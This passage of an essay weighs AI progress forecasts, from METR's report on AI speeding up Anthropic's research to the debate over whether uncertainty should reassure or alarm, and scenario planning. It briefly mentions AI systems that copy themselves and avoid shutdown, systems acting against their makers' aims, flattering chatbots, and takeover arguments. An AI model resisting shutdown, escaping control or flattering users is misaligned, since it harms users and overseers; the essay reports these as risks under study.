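The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what the team saw, including test scores for unreleased models, which the team did not try itself. The estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

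Part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The estimated speedup depends on how the analyst uses it:

| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| The same, allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |

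The last figure comes from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 again leaves out model uncertainty. Anthropic had also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

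METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, but Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the cause. One of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check that guess against the evidence Anthropic withheld. According to METR, the company wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. This funding arrangement makes its judgement more credible but doesn't replace the missing evidence.

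Doubling the pace of overall AI progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR, but did not work on the report or see the withheld evidence.) AI improves through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power and labour matter about equally, researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

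In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten but supports it only weakly, because the staff answered with emoji reactions and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Cotra also says the true figure could be much higher or lower than hers.

For their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That would put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027, although AI's help with research had been the scenario's worst result in February. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three. If they had started from a total speedup of 1.4 and still attributed 80% of it to AI, AI's share would have been about 1.3. Mowshowitz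 reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would have surprised few people. The size of the revision therefore depends heavily on METR's headline figure and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

The group got new dates by keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027, and it was later when the runs also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

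But an event that a model considered very unlikely is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a reader in August had been 80% confident in the model, and had thought there was a 30% chance of such a speedup if the model was wrong. Using 4% for the model's own forecast, her confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.35,

or 35%, if she accepts the 1.7 figure. Lifland and colleagues did look for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods, which rely less on it, are probably a better guide, and most of them still give dates in 2027.

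### When revisions are a bad sign

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone who substantially revised their forecast after METR's report must have made a mistake earlier. The companies had been describing rapid acceleration for months, and Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before the report. Mowshowitz considers a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

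His criticism is fair when applied to forecasters who ignored public evidence because it came from the companies. It applies less to Lifland and colleagues' August forecast, which they published before the Opus 5.5 figure came out. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see an event she gave a 4% chance, so a large revision alone doesn't prove an earlier mistake. A forecaster who never changed her mind after such a surprise would be harder to trust.

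But as Carlsmith argued, a consistent forecaster can't expect her probability to move in a particular direction on average. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that a superhuman researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, and is waiting for a test result next month. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a good result, which would raise her forecast to 75%, and a 70% chance of a poor one, which would lower it to 25%. Her expected forecast next month is

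0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40%,

the same as today. She can say that her forecast will probably fall, but the likely fall is small and the unlikely rise is large, so they cancel out.

This rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. Suppose another forecaster gives a 60% chance that the event will happen in 2027 and a 40% chance that it will happen in 2040. Her median is 2027. If 2027 ends without the event, her median moves to 2040, and it could not have moved to an earlier year. A forecaster whose median keeps getting later may therefore be consistent.

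The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test of how much beliefs move. They measure movement by squaring each change in a forecaster's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain. For someone who revises rationally,

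expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

The test result satisfies this. The forecaster's uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It falls to 0.1875 whether she moves to 75% or 25%, so the reduction is 0.0525. Her expected movement is 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.15², which is also 0.0525.

The equation can help show whether a forecaster overreacts to news or responds too slowly. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, then to 30%, 80%, 30% and 80% has a total movement of 1.09, but her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09, so she is probably overreacting. Someone who goes from 50% to 100% in five steps of 10 points has a total movement of only 0.05, although her uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. She is probably reacting too slowly, like the people in Carlsmith's warning who keep getting more worried. The two sides of the equation are equal only on average and can differ by chance in a single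 history, so it takes many forecasts to judge a forecaster this way.

AI 2027 has had too few revisions for this test. Its authors have mostly publicised medians, and they changed the milestone in December 2025, the assumptions in August 2026 and the milestone again in November. The dates moved earlier three times in a row in 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the authors react too slowly, because three coin tosses would all land the same way a quarter of the time. The three forecasters also share data and a model, so their revisions are not independent evidence.

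The authors moved away from the date in their title in 2025, when progress looked slower, which is evidence against the suspicion that they are defending it. We can't tell from their revisions whether they give too much weight to the latest few months, because both a sensible forecaster and an overreacting one would move their dates later after a slow period and earlier after fast ones, as they did. If they published their probability of the same milestone by the same date every quarter, readers could begin to tell the difference.

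Lifland's August forecast already gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027, so someone who had planned around the whole range rather than the median would have been less surprised by November.

### Asking opponents what would change their minds

A forecaster can also say in advance which events would make her revise a forecast. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe one with 22 participants, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran on the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median probability was 20% in the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mostly superforecasters.

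The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

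Opponents can agree on a good question and still each expect the other side to move towards their own view. Suppose a concerned participant would raise her forecast from 20% to 24% if the answer was yes and lower it to 14% if it was no. She gives "yes" a 60% chance, so her expected forecast is still 20%. A sceptic who gives "yes" only a 10% chance expects her forecast to fall to 0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 14%, or 15%. Both are being consistent, and they can't learn which of them was wrong about the question until it is answered.

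The small movement may reflect the participants' stubbornness, or events before 2030 may reveal little about a catastrophe that could come decades later. The study also can't separate opinion from background, because the concerned participants were all experts and most of the sceptics were generalists.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century may therefore be about how quickly AI will transform the world, and evidence on that could arrive much sooner than 2100.

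## Whether uncertainty counts equally against pessimists and optimists

When forecasters move a date by years within three months, people can respond that nobody knows how AI will turn out. Some conclude from this uncertainty that they can ignore warnings of catastrophe, and others that AI is too dangerous to build. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander, who later helped to write AI 2027, argued about what follows from it.

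### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, begins with the unusual period most living Americans have known. Their country dominated much of the world, and no technology changed life radically. He expects AI to end that period, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come, and nobody is good at predicting the medium- or long-term effects of such technologies.
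2. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely, including the ones in which it destroys humanity.
3. Destruction is easier to describe than success, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate become more pessimistic the longer they talk.
4. The old stability is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option.
5. People should therefore go ahead with AI.

He calls his attitude "radical agnosticism". He still favours work on making AI safe, and has funded some.

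The claim about printing is largely right. A bookseller in 1470 could have guessed that books would get cheaper and that copyists would lose work, but not that the Reformation would follow within 50 years. Yet Cowen also writes that the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad, which is itself a long-range forecast. He supports it by saying that anyone replaying the past would choose to have the printing press, despite the wars of religion and Mao's Red Book. That argument relies on what people know about earlier technologies, so it would be no use to someone who was truly agnostic.

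The second premise is true of a complete story, such as the race ending of AI 2027, but not necessarily of extinction, which could happen in many ways.

The third premise is about psychology, and the bias could run in the opposite direction. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people tend to overlook the many ways a plan can fail. Destruction may also be easy to describe because it is easy to carry out. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) expects science eventually to discover "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Everyone else would have to stop every attempt, because a single success would be enough.

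Cowen expects critics of his fourth premise to ask whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody can choose to stay on the ground. But passengers who must fly sooner or later can still ask for the plane to be inspected first. Similarly, the end of the old stability doesn't determine how fast people should build AI.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

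In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) accuses Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He considers three possible better versions of the argument.

Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so only a strong argument should move anyone from that low base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and such visits would have no base rate, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

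Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, so if there are a hundred, its chance is 1%. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and anyone could lower the estimated risk by adding more harmless possibilities. Alexander replies that this works only if the possibilities are all equally likely and equally specific, which nobody has shown.

The last version is that a danger nobody can prove should count as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it didn't.

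These replies defeat the step from "nobody can predict this" to "the risk is small", but not Cowen's whole case. Alexander quotes the passages on ignorance and then the conclusion, but leaves out the paragraphs in between, where Cowen gives other reasons for going ahead. Cowen argues that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity's survival. He also argues that it could prolong American leadership, while waiting could mean a "more Chinese" version of the problem of controlling AI, and he thinks no international agreement is available. Given these premises, he is comparing one risky course with another, so he doesn't need the risk from AI to be close to zero.

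But most of these premises are forecasts too. Several are about how states will behave, a subject on which Tetlock's specialists sometimes did no better than outsiders. Cowen can reply that they are short-range forecasts, which he thinks people can make, though imperfectly. His case might still hold if the chance of extinction is 1%, but it would be much harder to defend at 50%, so Alexander is right to ask him for a number.

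### Does ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?", where nobody has a reason to prefer yes to no. He is applying the principle of indifference, under which you give several possibilities the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them.

The answer then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities:

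| Possible outcomes, all treated as equally likely | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or survival | 50% |
| Extinction, survival with great benefits, or survival with little change | 33% |
| Extinction, or one of nine kinds of survival | 10% |
| One of nine kinds of extinction, or survival | 90% |

None of the people in the table has learned anything about AI. The person in the bottom row has merely listed plagues, drones and other causes of death as separate outcomes, and counted every kind of survival as a single outcome.

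Giving 50% to every uncertain statement can also produce contradictions. Suppose someone asks separately whether AI will cause extinction, whether people will survive and prosper as never before, and whether they will survive with little change. At most one of these can happen, but three answers of 50% add up to 150%.

Alexander found the same fault in the list of harmless aliens. He doesn't rely on the 50% rule for AI, where he gave a 33% chance of extinction after, he says, a lot of thought. He is still right on the narrower point that anyone who gives a low number needs a reason other than ignorance, but so does anyone who gives a high number or 50%.

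### The symmetry thesis

In this section, "ruin" means extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and "safety" means avoiding both. The symmetry thesis is that ignorance should make confident forecasts of either ruin or safety less extreme. More exactly, if a forecaster learns that she knows less than she thought, but not in which direction she was wrong, she should rely less on her argument and move towards the probability she would have given without it.

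Someone who says "nobody can know, so the risk is negligible" is denying that confident forecasts are possible while making one. Putting the chance of ruin at 1% means putting the chance of safety at 99%, which is a very confident forecast.

Uncertainty need not move pessimists and optimists by the same amount. For example, a pessimist might put the chance of ruin at 95% and an optimist might put it at 1%. If each gives half the weight to her own argument and half to a fallback figure of 30%, the pessimist drops to 62.5% and the optimist rises to 15.5%. The pessimist has moved further in percentage points, but the optimist now thinks the danger is about 15 times as large as before. With a fallback of 1%, the pessimist would have fallen to 48% and the optimist would not have moved. Both estimates move toward the fallback, so much of the dispute is about that figure, as it was when Ord and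 colleagues corrected for flawed arguments.

The difficulty of prediction gives forecasters little reason to change their estimates if they are already near the fallback. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of AI catastrophe, is publicly disputing the risk with Alexander. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction have ranged from one in five to one in three. Someone who finds those figures absurdly high needs evidence that AI is safer than Alexander thinks. The difficulty of prediction is a much better objection to Yudkowsky, who is close to certain of extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

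Both pessimists and optimists have proposed exceptions to this symmetry. The main ones rely on base rates, on the idea that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, on the poor record of past predictions of doom, and on the difference between total loss and delay.

### Base rates and who chooses them

An optimist can point out that people have made about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming and none has wiped out humanity. Alexander counters that a more intelligent species of human or near-human has followed an earlier one about a dozen times, and each time the earlier species died out. He doesn't endorse either reference class. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and he agrees with them that neither side can win it and both should avoid it.

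Laplace's rule of succession shows how far apart the two classes are. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule gives it a chance next time of

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no disasters in 100 inventions, the rule gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. With 12 extinctions in 12 cases, it gives 13/14, or about 93%. A third person might object that most inventions could never have killed everyone, and count only nuclear weapons and engineered germs. With no extinctions in those two cases, the rule gives 25%.

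A reference class is more useful if its members share the feature that would cause the outcome. People design, test and sell AI as they do other inventions, but no earlier invention could make its own plans. The extinct species faced more intelligent rivals, but they hadn't designed those rivals, nobody knows why most of these species died out, and some lasted a long time. *Homo erectus* survived until roughly 110,000 years ago, long after species with larger brains had appeared.

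An advocate can nearly always find a reference class that gives the answer she wants. To guard against this, she can set the rules for inclusion before she counts the cases and publish the results for the classes she rejected. Some critics think the method cannot work for AI even with these safeguards. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a sound probability needs either a class of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. They find neither for AI risk, and note that people's estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

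A base rate can favour one side when there is a good reason for choosing that base rate. This is compatible with the symmetry thesis, which concerns only what follows from ignorance, because a forecaster who uses a base rate is drawing on knowledge of past cases. The safe history of inventions is some evidence for the optimist, but that evidence is weaker the more AI differs from a tool.

### Predictable endings

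Some outcomes are easier to foresee than the events that lead to them. Yudkowsky has often used chess as an example: a beginner who plays the best chess program can't predict its moves, because to do that she would have to play as well as it does, but she can be almost sure that she will lose. He argues that people can likewise expect to lose to a far more intelligent AI without knowing how, a forecast Hayek would have called a pattern prediction.

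The beginner can be confident that she will lose because she knows that the program's goal of checkmating her conflicts with her own, that it has beaten much better players, and that the two sides start level. People know less about an AI more intelligent than they are. Whether its aims would conflict with theirs is the question in dispute, and it would start in a world where humans own the power stations and command the armies. The starting position matters because even the best chess program loses to a club player if it starts with few enough pieces.

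Optimists can use the chess comparison too. If a superhuman AI's goal were for people to live long and prosperous lives, the same reasoning would imply that they probably would, by means nobody can foresee. The comparison supports the claim that a much more capable player tends to achieve its goals, but it doesn't show what goals AI will have.

Yudkowsky answers that very few of the goals an AI might have would leave room for humans. Counting goals has the same problem as counting outcomes, because the result depends on which goals someone treats as equally likely. Developers train an AI on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of, so its goals aren't picked at random. Yudkowsky argues that this training won't reliably produce the goals developers intend. He may be right, but that is a claim about how training works and needs its own evidence.

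Sceptics often ask for a believable account of how AI could defeat humanity. Nielsen points out that any route people can describe today doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover. The lack of a convincing story is therefore only weak evidence of safety. But someone who says that AI will cure every disease, and can't say how, can make the same argument.

Optimists can also point to predictable outcomes. Average incomes have risen in most of the world for two centuries, though nobody knew in advance which inventions would raise them. In most decades since 1820, a forecaster could have said "people will be richer in 50 years" and been right. That forecast relied on people continuing to direct the economy for their own benefit, which pessimists think AI could change.

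### The record of failed warnings

People have often predicted the end of civilisation, but it hasn't happened. Mueller (2026) collects examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, a British prime minister and others said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that he didn't believe anything could prevent it.

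Two other books often appear in such lists. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes, and that the world's death rate would rise substantially. Famines in that decade killed millions, not hundreds of millions, and the death rate fell. Ehrlich underestimated the effect of new wheat and rice varieties, much as American energy forecasters underestimated the effect of efficiency.

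*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a less clear case. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to study population, industry, farming, pollution and raw materials. The team projected that if existing trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within 100 years, and population and industry would then probably fall suddenly. That period runs until 2072. The book also gave figures for how long known reserves of several metals would last if consumption kept growing. Critics often count the book as a failure because those metals didn't run out by 2000, but these figures left out the reserves that mining companies later found.

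The team also varied their assumptions. When they doubled the supply of raw materials, for example, the model still ended in collapse, this time from pollution. Collapse therefore looked predictable even though its cause was uncertain, but every run used the same basic equations, so their agreement was weak evidence that the equations were right.

The record of human extinction predictions is biased because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Every such prediction that people can look back on has failed, however dangerous the past really was. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that humanity had met similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through. His observation is subject to the same bias, since only a species that had survived could make it.

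Survival may still be some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all 50 marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers dispute how much survivors can learn from having survived. Lesser disasters and near misses are better evidence, since people live to record them. The bias also can't explain why Ehrlich's forecasts failed, because billions of people would have survived the famines he predicted.

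Another defence is that warnings can prevent what they predict. Nielsen thinks a very strong argument that AI threatens human survival would probably make people act to avert the danger. This may explain why some predictions failed, but Morgenthau and Ehrlich can't use this defence because they said at the time that nothing could be done.

Mueller complains that today's alarmists are more careful. If they say AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years and nothing happens, they can claim to have been "90 percent right". His complaint is fair in the sense that such a forecast is hard to refute. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 10% or 1%. After ten safe years, and ignoring the bias in what survivors can observe, her confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to

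0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.476,

or about 48%. But for the same reason, the person who said 1% can't claim that those ten years proved her right.

Mueller's examples are also all failed warnings, which leaves out the many people in the 1930s who correctly warned of another world war. Reassuring predictions fail as well. Nielsen mentions Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander and trained explosives expert, who was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission said people's children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". A fair test would compare all the confident long-range predictions made at a given time. The 2022 tournament came closest to such a test, and its forecasters were too cautious about AI and too hopeful about climate technology.

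### Unequal losses and the cost of delay

People insure their houses without expecting a fire, because a fire would cost far more than the premium. Similarly, a government that puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably spend a great deal to prevent it. The size and permanence of a loss are reasons to act against it, but they don't affect how likely it is, so they can't justify raising the estimate from 5% to 50%.

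Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would soon lead to treatments that prevent one death in ten, and that governments hold it back for ten years. About 60 million people would die as a result of the delay. That is 0.75% of the 8 billion people now alive, so if only their lives count, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 3.75 points.

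How long a delay in technological development is justified can depend more on ethics than on the forecast. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if every possible future life counts equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive would accept only a much shorter delay.

The calculation assumes that delay makes AI safer. Cowen thinks delay could instead let China take the lead and leave other threats unsolved for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one widely used system could affect everyone who depends on it. These predictions are uncertain too, but if they are right, restrictions could cause deaths in the meantime and also increase the risk.

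A government can usually lift a pause on a technology if it turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a reason for caution under uncertainty, but a limited one. Lifting a pause doesn't bring back patients who died waiting for treatments it delayed, and a country that loses its technical lead may not regain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this style of calculation for AI policy, arguing that the probabilities and the effects of each policy are too uncertain to multiply. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, whereas the argument from irreversible loss puts it on those who want to build. Assigning the burden to either side doesn't change how likely a catastrophe is. A government that declines to estimate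 the risk still has to decide what to allow, so it will be acting on some view of the danger.

### Applying the thesis to optimists

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is the best-known hopeful account by the head of an AI company. He imagines AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and suggests it could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Doctors might then prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases and eliminate most cancer, and the human lifespan might double.

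He presents this as what could happen if everything goes right, which makes it a projection. He also accepts that experiments take time however clever the scientist is, and sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace. The essay is therefore more cautious about politics than about medicine, which fits the better record of technical forecasts.

Readers can easily overlook the condition. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites the essay as an example of AI executives predicting a century of progress in a few years. But Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly. If the medical progress had a 60% chance of arriving on time in the other 75% of cases, its overall chance would be 45%. Like the events in AI 2027, this progress depends heavily on discoveries nobody has made and on other people's decisions,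 in this case those of regulators, hospitals and patients.

Other optimists don't attach any condition. In *The death of humanity*, an opinion article for *Fortune*, Messer (2026) says that humanity's death is not coming and that "the most magical age in human history" is coming instead. He says that everyone who predicts humanity's death is selling something. But people who sell AI have at least as much to gain from predicting a magical age, and the motives of people on either side are a poor guide to what will happen.

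Cowen has more recently challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that they already have. The worriers he knows told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia because they expect AI to become immensely powerful. The most extreme optimists expect the same, but the two groups disagree about whether the result will be ruin or abundance. The success of that investment is evidence for the forecast they share, but almost no evidence about which result will follow.

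Evidence of rapid progress can make both extremes more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives ruin a 10% chance, abundance 30% and modest change 60%. She then sees progress that would be half as likely in a world heading for modest change as in one heading for ruin or abundance. Her probabilities become about 14% for ruin, 43% for abundance and 43% for modest change.

### Moderate forecasts are forecasts too

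Ignorance should make a forecaster's probabilities less extreme, but it isn't evidence that the outcome will be moderate. Slow social change from AI lies between ruin and paradise, but that doesn't make it more likely than either. Someone who is 95% sure of slow change is as confident as a pessimist who is equally sure of ruin.

Some critics reject both extremes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace both to 1990s science fiction, in which superhuman machines either eliminate people or make them like gods. That history may explain why these two stories dominate the debate, but it is weak evidence against either of them, since fiction writers have sometimes been right about technology. It is also not evidence for any particular speed of change.

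Kapoor and colleagues hold the most developed moderate position. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

That expectation is a forecast about society over many years, so it is open to the same doubts as the other forecasts. Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already accepted much of this in 2025, when they described their view as partly "a prediction about the foreseeable future of AI". They said that they couldn't be certain of it, that they meant to describe the median outcome, and that they hadn't tried to attach probabilities.

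This answer is candid, but it leaves out how confident they are. Readers can't tell from a median whether there is a 2% or a 30% chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years, and a government would prepare very differently for those two cases.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a long chain of causes separates an AI's abilities from its effects, so people have many chances to shape the result. They call this thesis "a very weak claim", and say that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess". Few observers foresaw the harm that some people would suffer from flattering chatbots, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections did not materialise. They report that Kokotajlo conceded that his 2021 scenario had been mostly wrong about the direction of social change, though it did well on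 the technology.

The weak claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply that change will take decades. A process with many steps can still be quick if each step is quick. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for a slower pace on earlier technologies. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will spread in a similar way unless there is specific evidence that it won't.

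They use a reference class here, although they think none exists for the risk of catastrophe. The two positions are consistent, because economists have measured how several important technologies spread, but nobody has measured how often superhuman AI causes a disaster. However, electricity could not redesign a factory, so if AI can do much of the reorganising itself, the comparison with earlier technologies will give dates that are too late. If the delays come mainly from laws, habits and the need to earn trust, the comparison may be fairly accurate.

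Kapoor and colleagues plan to test part of this by regularly giving AI systems long, open-ended research tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the systems wrote. This supports the group's view that AI is much weaker on work that is hard to check, but it is a single early result, and the technology is improving fast.

They also want to find out how drug testing could become faster and institutions could reform. If they succeed, society will change sooner than they expect.

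## Using scenarios to prepare without believing them

People who disagree about how fast AI will change society can sometimes still agree on what to do next. A hospital buys a backup generator without predicting when the next power cut will come. Scenario planners prepare for less familiar dangers in a similar way, by writing several contrasting accounts of the future, often without assigning them probabilities, and asking how a plan would do in each.

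### From nuclear strategy to the oil business

Herman Kahn, whose predictions for the year 2000 were overconfident, did much to develop the scenario method. According to Muehlhauser, he worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and turned to the long-term future a few years later. Nuclear strategists had no past cases from which to calculate probabilities, because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war.

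The oil company Shell took up Kahn's approach around 1970. Pierre Wack, an economist who led the work, describes the first attempt, at Shell's French company, in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). That attempt combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to produce four scenarios. Wack says the scenarios only restated uncertainties managers already recognised, and each pointed to a different strategy.

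The planners then tried to separate what was uncertain from what was almost bound to happen. Wack compares the near-certain events to floods on the lower Ganges, which anyone can predict will come within days of heavy monsoon rain upstream. When the planners studied the oil-producing countries one by one, they found that none had both large reserves and a use for all the money those reserves could earn. Saudi Arabia, for example, would gain little by pumping as much as its customers wanted. The planners concluded that producers would hold back oil and that prices would jump.

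In September 1972, Shell's planners showed its top managers two families of scenarios. In the first, a disruption to oil supplies came in 1975. In the second, supply kept up with demand, and the purpose was to show managers what they would have to believe to keep expanding as before. One scenario in the second family needed three "miracles". Companies had to find enormous reserves in every oil region, producers had to pump whatever consumers wanted, and a system with no spare capacity had to avoid any interruption from war or accident. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each region. If the four regions were independent, the chance of finding enough in all of them would have been below 1%.

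In 1973 the planners also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

The oil embargo began that October. Shell's planners had correctly predicted the disruption but expected it about two years later than it came. Wack found that no more than a third of the company's main decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios. The planners had also warned the governments of large oil-importing countries, and afterwards expected them to react only once the disruption had happened.

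Shell, often the main example of scenario planning, is a poor example of preparing for scenarios without believing them. By 1973 its planners were sure that a disruption would come and were unsure only of its date and size. Much of their success therefore came from a good forecast, which the scenarios helped them explain to sceptical managers. The story also comes from the man who ran the project, and people remember it because it ended well. The business magazine strategy+business notes that Shell still made some extremely costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and that most companies find it hard to turn scenarios into decisions.

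### Searching many futures for failures

A small set of scenarios leaves out most of what could happen. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to test policies against. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and some systems act against their makers' aims. For the first version, in 2023, the office took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. An official who tests a policy against only those five does not find out how it would do in the other eight.

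The office gives no probabilities. This avoids false precision, but readers may assume the five scenarios are equally likely and give Take-Off a 20% chance only because there are five.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed a way to examine far more futures. They were concerned with deep uncertainty, in which the people making a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or the value of different outcomes. Their method, robust decision making, looks for a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures instead of the best policy for one forecast. It works like this:

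1. List the options, the uncertainties, the ways of measuring success, and the possible relationships between them.
2. Use a computer to create many futures, from hundreds to millions, and calculate how each option does in each future.
3. Search for futures in which the most promising option fails.
4. Revise the option to deal with those failures, and test it again.
5. Show the decision makers where the final option still fails, so that they can choose whether to accept the risk.

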